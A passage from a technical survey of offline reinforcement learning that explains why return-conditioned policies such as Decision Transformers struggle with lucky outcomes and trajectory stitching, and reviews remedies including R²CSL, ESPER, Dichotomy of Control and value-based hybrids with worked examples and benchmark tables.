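Value-based methods can occasionally work without completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites a 2021 procedure by Xie and Jiang that needs only realizability, but it also cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that realizability and good data coverage are not enough in general.

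Even completeness does not guarantee success. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct a problem with only four candidate value functions, where both network assumptions hold and the data cover everything the best policy does. When the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives, the amount of data needed still grows with the number of states. Narrowing down the value function is not always enough to determine which policy is safe to use. They also prove guarantees under additional conditions, including what they describe as the first analysis of CQL beyond values stored in a table.

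### Choosing a new target at every step

The guarantees for return conditioning rely on consistent targets, but these also limit the policy to returns that occur in the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a method called R²CSL. At each step, R²CSL replaces the remaining target with the highest return-to-go that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state.

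Their example has one state, three steps and three recorded trajectories, each of which repeats a single action. The table gives the reward at each step, with the return-to-go in brackets:

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 (80) | 0 (10) | 10 (10) |
| B | 65 (81) | 15 (16) | 1 (1) |
| C | 40 (75) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |

A standard return-conditioned policy with a target of 81 repeats action B and earns 81. R²CSL uses targets of 81, 35 and 15, so it takes actions B, C and C and earns 65 + 20 + 15 = 100. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the R²CSL policy does at least as well as any policy with consistent targets drawn from the data. With limited data, their bound on its error shrinks at the same $1/N^{1/4}$ rate as in the earlier analysis.

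R²CSL still misses the best sequence, which is A, C, C, for a return of 105. At the first step it prefers B because B's label is 81 and A's is 80, but those labels reflect what each trajectory did afterwards. Liu and colleagues therefore add a relabelling procedure, which works backwards through each trajectory:

$$\tilde g_h = r_h + \max\{\,f^\star(s_{h+1}),\; \tilde g_{h+1}\}$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, $f^\star(s_{h+1})$ is the best label at the next state before this pass, and $\tilde g_{h+1}$ is the trajectory's own updated label. One pass changes the first-step labels to 105 for A, 100 for B and 75 for C, so the policy now starts with A. In any deterministic environment, $H-1$ passes are enough to recover the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

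This result brings return conditioning closer in theory to value-based methods. In a deterministic environment, repeated relabelling is dynamic programming, as Liu and colleagues note in their proof. The final labels are the optimal action values among recorded actions. As in IQL, the calculation leaves out unrecorded actions such as taking the stairs.

In large environments, few states repeat exactly, so R²CSL trains a second network to estimate the best return-to-go. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to train it. *Expectile regression*, which uses the lopsided squared error from IQL, can estimate a return that no trajectory achieved. *Quantile regression* replaces the squared error with an absolute one. In a deterministic environment stored as a table, it recovers the exact maximum, given enough data and a high enough setting for how strongly it favours large returns. The right setting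 depends on return coverage. In a maze where 10% of the trajectories showed how to reach the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. With 1%, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

Liu and colleagues tested R²CSL on the D4RL locomotion tasks without the relabelling passes. With the small return-conditioned network from Emmons and colleagues, the average score rose from 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets to 66.9 with R²CSL. With a Decision Transformer, it rose only from 74.7 to 76.5. In two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, the Decision Transformer version scored no more than 3.4, so choosing better targets did not solve tasks that require combining many pieces of behaviour. Liu and colleagues also tried adding learned action values on one of these mazes, and the score rose to about 50.

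R²CSL still needs a nearly deterministic environment. In a random environment, the highest recorded return from a state may result more from luck than from good choices, and Liu and colleagues leave this problem open.

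## Why lucky outcomes mislead return-conditioned policies

The logged data doesn't show whether a high return came from good decisions or good luck, so a return-conditioned policy learns to imitate the actions that preceded it in either case. This is why the guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues requires a nearly deterministic environment.

### The gambling example

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a game that lasts one step. The player has three actions, and the dataset contains each of them equally often. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The second gamble also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. With a target return of 1, the formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy gives:

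| Action | Share of the data | Chance of a return of 1 | Product | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy's average return is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, even though the user asked for a return of 1, which the safe action guarantees.

More data would not help, because the numbers in the table are exact probabilities rather than estimates. A larger dataset or network only brings the model closer to gambling exactly a third of the time. The examples with a return of 1 always include every gamble that won and none that lost. Paster and colleagues checked this in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of a 5-million-step dataset did not improve the Decision Transformer.

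Raising the target return can make the policy perform worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, while another always yields 10. With a target of 100, the policy always takes the first action and averages 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that a high target favours actions with the best possible outcomes rather than the best average. A value-based method would choose the second action.

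### When no target works

A user could fix that last example by lowering the target to 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed another in which no target works. The return is always 0 or 1. The good action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, but the operators chose it only a fraction ε of the time. Otherwise they chose the bad action, which pays 1 with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and a target of 1:

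| Action | Operators' choice | Chance of a return of 1 | Product | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 1/2 |

The policy's average return is 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The only other possible target is 0, which would make the policy choose the bad action almost every time. A smaller ε makes the environment more predictable, but it also makes the good action rarer in the data, so the policy still splits its choices evenly.

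This policy does at least beat the operators, who averaged 0.18. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this is no accident. If every episode ends in success or failure, and the model learns the conditional probabilities exactly, conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy. The relative improvement from any state is at least

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

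Here $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the mean and standard deviation are over the operators' choices. In the example this comes to 1.78, which matches the relative increase from 0.18 to 0.5. When the actions have similar chances of success, conditioning on success hardly changes the policy. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

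The guarantee does not cover a target such as 100 in Yang and colleagues' example. If the operators had chosen both actions equally often, they would have averaged 5.5, while the policy given that target would average 1. Russo explains that reaching a high return is only a proxy for a high average return. In a simulated choice among 100 actions, one action reliably returned about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often returned close to 0 or 1. Counting only returns above a fairly high threshold as successes improved the policy, because the reliable action passed the threshold more often than the others. At higher thresholds, the policy favoured the volatile actions and did worse than choosing at random.

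Russo also describes a way to label successes that preserves the original objective. It rescales returns to between 0 and 1, then marks each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In Yang and colleagues' example, the risky action would then succeed 1% of the time and the safe one 10%. If both actions were equally common in the data, the policy would choose the safe action 10 times out of 11 and earn an average return of about 9.2. This labelling removes the bias towards volatile actions, but the policy still improves only slightly when the actions have similar average returns.

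### Which goals a policy can reliably achieve

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $z$ be any goal that a policy conditions on, such as a return or a final state, and assume again that the model learns the conditional probabilities exactly. If the goal occurs in the data, the policy achieves it every time if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

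Knowing that an episode reached the goal must therefore add no information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 1 in the gambling game doesn't meet this condition, because the first gamble wins half the time in the full dataset but every time among the trajectories that returned 1. Imitating those trajectories reproduces the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". The goal of taking the safe action meets the condition because it depends only on what the player does.

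The original version of the theorem also covered policies that see only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in which a policy chooses 0 or 1 at each of two steps and must make the same choice twice. A policy with no memory of its first choice fails half the time, even though nothing in the environment is random. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy that remembers the whole history, although policies without memory worked well in their experiments.

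### ESPER

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average that leaves out luck. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters that reflect what the player did, not how the environment responded.
2. A second network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, but with these averages in place of the recorded returns.

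The first phase is the difficult one. The clustering network assigns a label $I$ to each trajectory and trains to minimise

$$-\beta_{\text{act}}\log P(a_t \mid s_t, I) \;+\; \beta_{\text{adv}}\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

The second term penalises labels that help a separate network predict the next state, which pushes information about luck out of the labels. Putting every trajectory in one cluster would satisfy that term, so the first term favours labels that help predict the actions. The two β constants weight the two terms. In the gambling game, the clusters should correspond to the three actions. The first gamble then has a label of −2.5 whether it won or lost, and only the safe action has a label of 1.

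Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three random tasks, each with a best possible average of 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, careful play guarantees a win. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the data came from a player who always used that column and hoped for this mistake. A policy conditioned on winning therefore learns a mix of careful play and a gamble that usually fails.

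The Decision Transformer's score of 0.80 is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, Paster and colleagues report that the model could not exceed 0.2, and a smaller return-conditioned network scored 0.24. CQL ran with a library's default settings, so ESPER's lead over it might shrink if CQL were tuned.

On the nearly deterministic locomotion tasks, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7. Similar scores are expected here, because without luck ESPER can put each trajectory in its own cluster and keep its original return.

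ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. Yang and colleagues add that it does not account for random rewards. ESPER can also give two very different behaviours the same label if their average returns are equal, and the policy may then mix them.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned summary $z$ of what happens over the next 20 steps, instead of on a return. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and this summary, subject to two constraints:

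$$\text{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The summary can contain information about future actions, but not about rewards or state changes that were due to luck. In practice, a penalty in the training loss enforces the constraints approximately.

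Earlier methods limited the total amount of information about the future in $z$. A tight limit removed useful information about actions, while a loose one let through information about luck.

At run time, the program samples many possible summaries for the starting state, a value network predicts the average return for each, and the policy uses the one with the highest prediction. The user does not set a target return. The value network learns from recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues prove that if the constraints hold and the networks fit the data perfectly, the predicted return equals the policy's actual average return.

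On Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action problem, with 1,000 recorded choices, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average, while return conditioning and filtered behaviour cloning favoured neither action. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on FrozenLake, where a player crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways. Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer did about equally well when the data collector had acted at random 30% of the time. At 70%, Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably, but the Decision Transformer was hardly better than behaviour cloning. Dichotomy of Control does not solve stitching, however.

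### Planners that assume good luck

Trajectory planners can make a similar mistake while searching. Because the Trajectory Transformer ranks sampled futures by their predicted totals, it selects for favourable events as well as good actions. Suppose one action leads to a return of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another to 6 or 4 with equal probability. The averages are 0 and 5, but a candidate with a return of 10 ranks first, so the planner takes the worse action. Sampling more candidates makes a lucky one more likely to appear.

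*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in driving, where the same turn can end safely or in a crash, depending on what other drivers intend. In the paper's simplest test, the car ahead might or might not brake. A Decision Transformer given the highest target return crashed about half the time.

Their planner, SPLT, uses one model for the driver's behaviour and another for how the world responds. For each behaviour, it generates several possible responses and records the lowest predicted return. It then picks the behaviour whose lowest predicted return is highest. In the example above, the lowest returns are −10 and 4, so it picks the second action.

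Considering only the worst case can make a planner too cautious, because it ignores how likely that case is. Such a planner would choose a certain reward of 1 over a 99% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 0. Separating the two models also may not fully remove the effect of luck. Yang and colleagues argue that SPLT's learned codes can still contain information about random events that the policy cannot reproduce. IQL did better than SPLT on NoCrash, a set of tests in the driving simulator CARLA.

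### Treating actions as evidence

A separate error can arise when the operators knew something that isn't in the log. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model then learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew.

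In these recordings, the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model runs, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model's random choice provides no such evidence.

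The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, meaning actions set from outside the process that produced the data. If θ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result, the two calculations are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have chosen this action, so the model learns only from the action's result.

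Ortega and colleagues show the effect with five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At the start, each machine has a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose the model plays the third machine and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knows, that machine's probability of being the best rises to 33%. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model settled on the wrong machine twice with the first approach and found the best machine every time with the second.

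A Decision Transformer can make this error because its own past actions are part of its input. Ortega and colleagues point out that a target return can also mislead the model about hidden facts. Suppose the parcel robot's lift is sometimes broken, and the operators knew when, but the log doesn't record it. A target that is only achievable with a working lift makes the model act as if the lift works, even though the target has no effect on the lift.

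The remedy is hard to apply offline. If an expert is available during training, the model can choose an action and learn from what the expert would have done instead. With a fixed log, the rest of a trajectory no longer applies once the model departs from the recorded action. Another trajectory that begins with the model's action may come from an episode where the hidden fact was different. Even a log containing every possible sequence would not solve this. Ortega and colleagues describe this problem as open and say solving it requires assumptions about what the operators knew.

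The error disappears if the recorded state includes everything the operators used to make their choices. It is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact, for example when a camera image shows an out-of-order sign.

### Which tasks are random enough

The locomotion tasks and Atari games that dominate the benchmarks are nearly deterministic, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a method handles lucky outcomes. Paster and colleagues expect luck to matter in driving, conversation and navigating unfamiliar places. By contrast, Russo notes that a language model writing a single answer works in a deterministic environment, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text. In a conversation, the other person's replies introduce randomness.

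In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) simulated a more practical case, a wireless network with three base stations and five moving users. The policy adjusted how strong a signal each station required before a user could connect. The Decision Transformer scored 95.1 when the users moved within small areas and 81.5 when they roamed widely. With wide roaming, a mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by chance.

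Helson and colleagues then removed parts of the data from the wide-roaming version. They also tested the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer, a 2023 method that adds a network trained to predict average returns and favours actions with high predicted averages.

| Training data | Decision Transformer | Critic-guided version |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Half the mediocre ones removed | 81.7 | 83.5 |
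| Half of both kinds removed | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| Half the expert ones removed | 59.9 | 67.9 |

Removing half the expert trajectories hurt performance more than removing half of the whole dataset, even though it left more data. Helson and colleagues suggest that lucky mediocre trajectories then made up a larger share of the high-return examples. But scores varied widely over the 30 test episodes, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

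The clearest difference appeared with *fading*, random changes in signal strength that affect the rewards but not the recorded states. The Decision Transformer's score fell to 47.7, while the critic-guided version scored 80.4 and CQL 94.0. In LunarLander, strong random wind lowered the Decision Transformer's score only from 90.4 to 83.5, and the critic-guided version's score barely changed.

The type of randomness therefore matters as well as the amount. An agent that copes with one kind may not cope with another, so Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, built a version of Atari with several kinds. They tested agents that learn a model of the environment, not Decision Transformers. Opponents are another source of luck, since a high return may only mean that the recorded opponent played badly, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025)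 points out.

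## Combining parts of different trajectories

Even in a deterministic environment, a return-conditioned policy can miss a good route because no recorded trajectory followed it from start to finish. Value-based methods can find such a route by stitching together parts of different trajectories.

### A map with three places

Suppose the parcel robot's log covers three places, A, B and C, and the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal. Half the trips from A went to B and then into a dead end. The other half took a side road that didn't reach the goal either. Every trip from C went through B to the goal. The best route from A is through B to the goal, but no operator drove it.

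| Recorded step | Return-to-go in the log | Value after Bellman updates |
|---|---|---|
| B to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| C to B | 1 | 1 |
| B to the dead end | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1 |
| A to the side road | 0 | 0 |

The Bellman update uses one recorded step at a time. If all values start at 0, the update for the step from B to the goal raises that step's value to 1. The update for the step from A to B then adds its reward of 0 to the value of the best action at B, which is now 1. That action comes from a trip that started at C, but the update doesn't depend on where a trip started. The step from A to B therefore also gets a value of 1, and a robot that always chooses the highest-valued action reaches the goal from A.

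A return-conditioned policy learns from the middle column, where both roads out of A have a return-to-go of 0. With a target return of 1 at A, it has no examples to imitate. With a target return of 0, it picks each road half the time. If it reaches B, the target is still 0, so it turns into the dead end.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a similar example and point out that the user could raise the target to 1 at B. A policy that receives only the current state would then reach the goal on half its trips. A Decision Transformer could still fail, because its window shows that the robot came from A, and no recorded trip from A had a return of 1.

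Zhou and colleagues prove a more general limit for return-conditioned policies without history. Two environments with different rewards can produce exactly the same training examples, so a policy trained on them falls half a point or more short of the best return in at least one of the two. This can happen even when the environments are deterministic and the data contain every action in every state.

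### An easy test and a hard one

When a neural network receives a target that never occurred at A, it might still extrapolate correctly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by adding a wall to their simulation of a point on a plane. In their easy dataset, some trajectories went straight up from the start, and others began on the left and went to the goal. Going up from the start led to places from which the second group had reached the goal.

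The small return-conditioned network from Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as the value-based methods and beat filtered behaviour cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely. Every training trajectory from the starting point continued to the top of the plane, and the model also went to the top when its context window contained its steps from that point.

The hard dataset added a third group of trajectories, which headed right from the starting position. The small network now did no better than filtered behaviour cloning, which explains its earlier success on the easy dataset. There, every trajectory from the starting position went up, so a network that ignored the unfamiliar target would go up too. It would then reach states visited by the other group, where the high target matched recorded examples. The network had copied the usual behaviour up to that point, without learning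 that going up was useful.

TD3+BC also struggled on the hard dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the causes were unstable training and the method's behaviour-cloning term, which pulls the policy towards the rightward trajectories.

### Stitching as generalisation

Outside small examples, trajectories rarely meet at an exact point like B. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path almost never does. When paths don't cross, even a Bellman update can join them only if the network assigns similar values to similar states.

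*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats stitching as a form of generalisation. It studies policies that receive a goal state, and tests them on pairs of states and goals that both appear in the data but never in the same trajectory. On the map, A and the goal are such a pair. Training always pairs a state with a later one from the same trajectory, so it never includes this pair, and more data from the same operators would not add it. Yet the log contains enough information to connect the two, since a plain clone of the operators, which receives only the present state, would sometimes drive from A to B and then on to the goal.

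Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs tested in D4RL's mazes already occur together in the training data, so a good score there doesn't necessarily require stitching. They built new maze datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, then tested the models on routes between regions. Both the Decision Transformer and the small network performed poorly. Training the Decision Transformer on ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

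Their remedy is to create the missing pairs by data augmentation:

1. Take a training example, which has a state, an action and a goal that the trajectory later reached.
2. Find a state close to that goal in another trajectory.
3. Replace the goal with a state that came later in the other trajectory.

On the map, "from A, go to B in order to reach B" becomes "from A, go to B in order to reach the goal". This change improved the small network on five of six mazes. It also helped on image-based tasks, including one where the robot has to collect two keys even though each recorded policy had collected only one.

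The method needs a way to measure how close two states are. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance, which can be misleading because two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but not connected. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Decision Transformers trained this way often planned paths through walls.

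Bortkiewicz and colleagues question whether stitching needs bootstrapping. They trained agents to move boxes around a grid, and compared action values learned by bootstrapping with values learned directly from observed outcomes. In one test, agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The bootstrapping agent was nearly perfect with one box, while the others did much worse, but it failed every time with four. It sometimes carried a box towards the final quarter too early, which produced arrangements it had not encountered in training.

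In another test, agents practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most agents succeeded with or without bootstrapping, and enlarging the value network mattered more than the choice of training method. This is compatible with the finding that extra layers failed to help Decision Transformers, because these agents chose actions by their learned values instead of imitating recorded ones, and they collected 500 million steps of their own experience.

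### Relabelling returns with learned values

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) corrects the labels. The method first trains CQL on the dataset, then works backwards through each trajectory as in R²CSL's relabelling, but with CQL's value estimates in place of the best labels in the log. It keeps the recorded return wherever that is higher than the estimate. If CQL estimates B's value at 1, the label for the step from A to B rises from 0 to 1, and a Decision Transformer trained on the new labels then has a training example for a target of 1 at A. Yamagata and colleagues chose CQL because its pessimism should keep the estimates below the true values, so that a label rises only when there is good reason.

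One test used a six-by-six grid and a hundred random episodes, after the removal of one that came close to the best possible score. The standard Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the Decision Transformer trained on relabelled data 42.2. The relabelled version also worked on locomotion tasks that gave all the reward at the end of the episode, where CQL failed.

Relabelling changes the returns but not the sequences, so the log still contains no trajectory that goes from A through B to the goal. At B, the target return and the earlier steps may therefore point a model with a long history window towards different actions.

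### Shortening the history

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) addresses that second problem by training the model to estimate the highest return achievable after a given stretch of history. It uses the lopsided squared error from IQL, with the asymmetry parameter set to 0.99. At run time, the program tries several history lengths and keeps the one with the highest estimate. At B, the best recorded return is 0 for the history "A, then B" and 1 for "B" alone, so the program drops A from the window and the model heads for the goal.

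On six locomotion datasets, a Decision Transformer with a variable window scored 63.4 on average, compared with 52.5 for a standard Decision Transformer and 66.7 for IQL. The largest gains over the standard version were on the medium-replay data, which mix good and bad behaviour. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the variable window scored 89.0, compared with 67.6 for a fixed window of 20 steps and 62.6 for one of 5 steps.

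A shorter history helps only after the robot has reached B. At A, both roads still have a recorded return of 0, whatever the length of the history. This may be why the method brought almost no improvement in AntMaze, where a robot has to make many correct turns before it can join a trajectory that earned a reward.

### Generating the missing trajectories

Zhou and colleagues add stitched trajectories to the dataset. They train a model of the environment and a clone of the behaviour policy, then run the clone in the model to generate new trajectories. Because the clone receives only the current state, it sometimes goes from A to B and on to the goal. They keep only the generated trajectories whose predicted return exceeds the highest return in the data, and train a return-conditioned policy on those. No step uses a Bellman update, so the method does not require Bellman completeness.

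In a maze whose dataset contained a long detour to the goal and a separate first half of the short route, the best recorded return was 71.8. The Decision Transformer scored 57.2, CQL 34.8 and the new method 91.5. They also tested three robot-arm tasks where some trajectories showed only the first half of the job and others only the second:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Clone alone | Full method |
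|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a tray | 0% | 22% | 7% | 48% |
| Open a drawer, take out an object | 0% | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| Close one drawer, open another, take out an object | 0% | 34% | 61% | 68% |

In the last task, the clone alone did nearly as well as the full method, so most of its advantage over the Decision Transformer came from the clone.

The approach relies on the clone finding good combinations by chance. If a route has ten junctions like B and the clone chooses correctly half the time at each, only about one generated trajectory in a thousand will succeed. Keeping the trajectories with the highest predicted returns also favours those whose returns the model overestimates. In a random environment, it would also favour trajectories whose high returns came from luck, a problem Zhou and colleagues do not resolve.

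### Conditioning on the highest available value

Lei and colleagues give the policy an extra input, a value that estimates how likely an action is to lead to the goal. A generative model estimates this value for each recorded action, and a second model, again trained with the lopsided squared error, predicts the highest value available in the current state. At run time, the policy receives that maximum and predicts an action to match. Neither estimate uses bootstrapping.

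Their illustration closely resembles the map above. They give the step from A to B a one-half chance of reaching the goal, because half the recorded departures from B went there. However, the generative model trains on goals from the same trajectory, and no trip from A reached the goal, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would estimate the chance as 0. The stitching seems to depend on the network generalising between trajectories, which is also how Bortkiewicz and colleagues explain why their agents succeed without bootstrapping.

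A version of the method for tasks with returns did much better than earlier sequence models in AntMaze:

| AntMaze dataset | Decision Transformer | Elastic version | Q-conditioned version | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 64.5 | 67.8 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Medium maze (play) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 78.5 |
| Large maze (play) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 38.2 | 53.5 |
| Average of six datasets | 21.1 | 21.1 | 52.7 | 72.0 |

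Lei and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from an earlier paper and reported the best score from each run, which tends to make any method look better than it is. These choices could explain the difference from IQL in the small maze, but the gaps in the larger mazes are too wide for that.

### Adding values to the training loss

Another group of hybrids puts a value function into the Decision Transformer's loss. The Q-value regularised Transformer, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards the model for predicting actions with high learned values, much as TD3+BC does with its actor. Zheng, Shen and colleagues, in *Value-Guided Decision Transformer*, combine this term with the weighting that IQL uses:

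$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{3(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\lVert \pi(\text{history})-a\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\, Q\big(s,\pi(\text{history})\big)\Big]$$

The first term is IQL's weighted imitation. The second term pushes the model's own action towards a higher value, and λ sets the strength of this push. Both $Q$ and $V$ are learned by bootstrapping. At run time, the program also tries several target returns, predicts five steps ahead for each, and takes the action with the highest total value.

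| Task | Decision Transformer | Relabelled returns | Value-guided | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, small | 59.2 | – | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| AntMaze, medium (diverse) | 7.5 | – | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Maze2D, small | 31.0 | 57.3 | 88.0 | 42.1 |
| Maze2D, medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 60.3 | 34.9 |

The value-guided model beat IQL everywhere except the medium AntMaze, where another table in the same paper gives its score as 20.0. These AntMaze scores are not directly comparable with those of Lei and colleagues, which come from a newer version of the data. In the small AntMaze, the model scored 95.9 with both training terms and no search at run time, while none of the three components scored more than 75.1 alone. The search mattered more in the medium Maze2D, where it raised the score from 40.5 to 60.3.

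### Conditioning on an advantage

The *advantage* of an action, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that state. In a method called ACT, Gao and colleagues gave the advantage to a Decision Transformer as a label in place of the return, rather than using it as a weight.

With an advantage label, the user can ask for a better-than-usual action in every state without knowing what return is achievable. An accurate advantage is also less affected by luck than a recorded return. Whether the policy can stitch depends on how the values behind the label are estimated. On the map, bootstrapped values give the step from A to B a positive advantage, while values that exactly matched the recorded outcomes would give it an advantage of 0.

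In 2025, Frans and colleagues connected this idea to classifier-free guidance, the technique that Decision Diffuser uses to exaggerate the effect of a label. If "good" marks actions with a positive advantage, guidance of strength $w$ aims for the policy

$$\pi_w(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a\mid s)\,P(\text{good}\mid s,a)^w$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is again how often the operators chose the action. Suppose two actions are equally common, and the model gives them an 80% and a 40% chance of being good. With $w=1$, which is ordinary conditioning, the policy picks the better action two-thirds of the time. With $w=3$, it does so eight times out of nine. Frans and colleagues prove that reweighting actions in this way improves on the original policy if the advantages are correct. The user can change $w$ at run time, without retraining, but a higher $w$ also makes the policy rely more heavily on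 any errors in the labels.

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage labels to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a policy that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. A value network learns from the outcomes of recorded episodes to predict how far the robot is from finishing its task. Actions that make enough progress get a text label for positive advantage, as do all corrections by human operators. At run time, the policy always receives the positive label. The company reported that the method more than doubled completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. The robots collected new attempts between rounds of training, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a fixed dataset.

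### What a wrong value can do

Most of these fixes reintroduce a learned value function, which can overestimate values. How harmful an error is depends on how the policy uses the value. Suppose the value network again assigns a value of 13 to the staircase on the landing.

A policy trained with the value term in its loss is the most exposed to the false value, because that term directly rewards it for choosing the stairs and only the imitation term counteracts this. Relabelling is safer because the policy still learns only from recorded actions, and those recorded at the landing don't include taking the stairs. However, the false value could raise the label for driving to the landing from 9 to 12, and so send the robot there when another route was better. Advantage weights and labels also apply only to recorded actions, although a bootstrapped error can make a poor recorded action look good.

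The Elastic Decision Transformer avoids errors from bootstrapping, but lucky outcomes distort its estimates more than they distort IQL's. Unlike IQL, it applies the asymmetric loss directly to recorded returns, so in a random environment its estimate would approach the highest recorded return, even if that return was due to luck.

Hybrids also take more computation. Zheng and colleagues report about five hours of training for their model and one hour for IQL, which has roughly a ninth as many parameters. Adding a Decision Transformer may not help someone who has already trained a good value function. In the small Maze2D maze, CQL scored 86.7 by itself, while the Decision Transformer trained on CQL's relabelled returns scored 57.3. Combining them makes more sense where value learning is itself difficult, as with the delayed rewards in Yamagata and colleagues' experiments.

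## Whether the policy delivers the return or safety limit it is asked for

After training, the target return is the user's main control over a Decision Transformer, and some users want a return below the maximum. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, give the example of video-game developers who need computer opponents for beginners as well as experts. One model could play at every level if its actual return matched the target. A user can also set a safety limit, and breaking it may do more harm than missing a target return.

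### Requested and achieved returns

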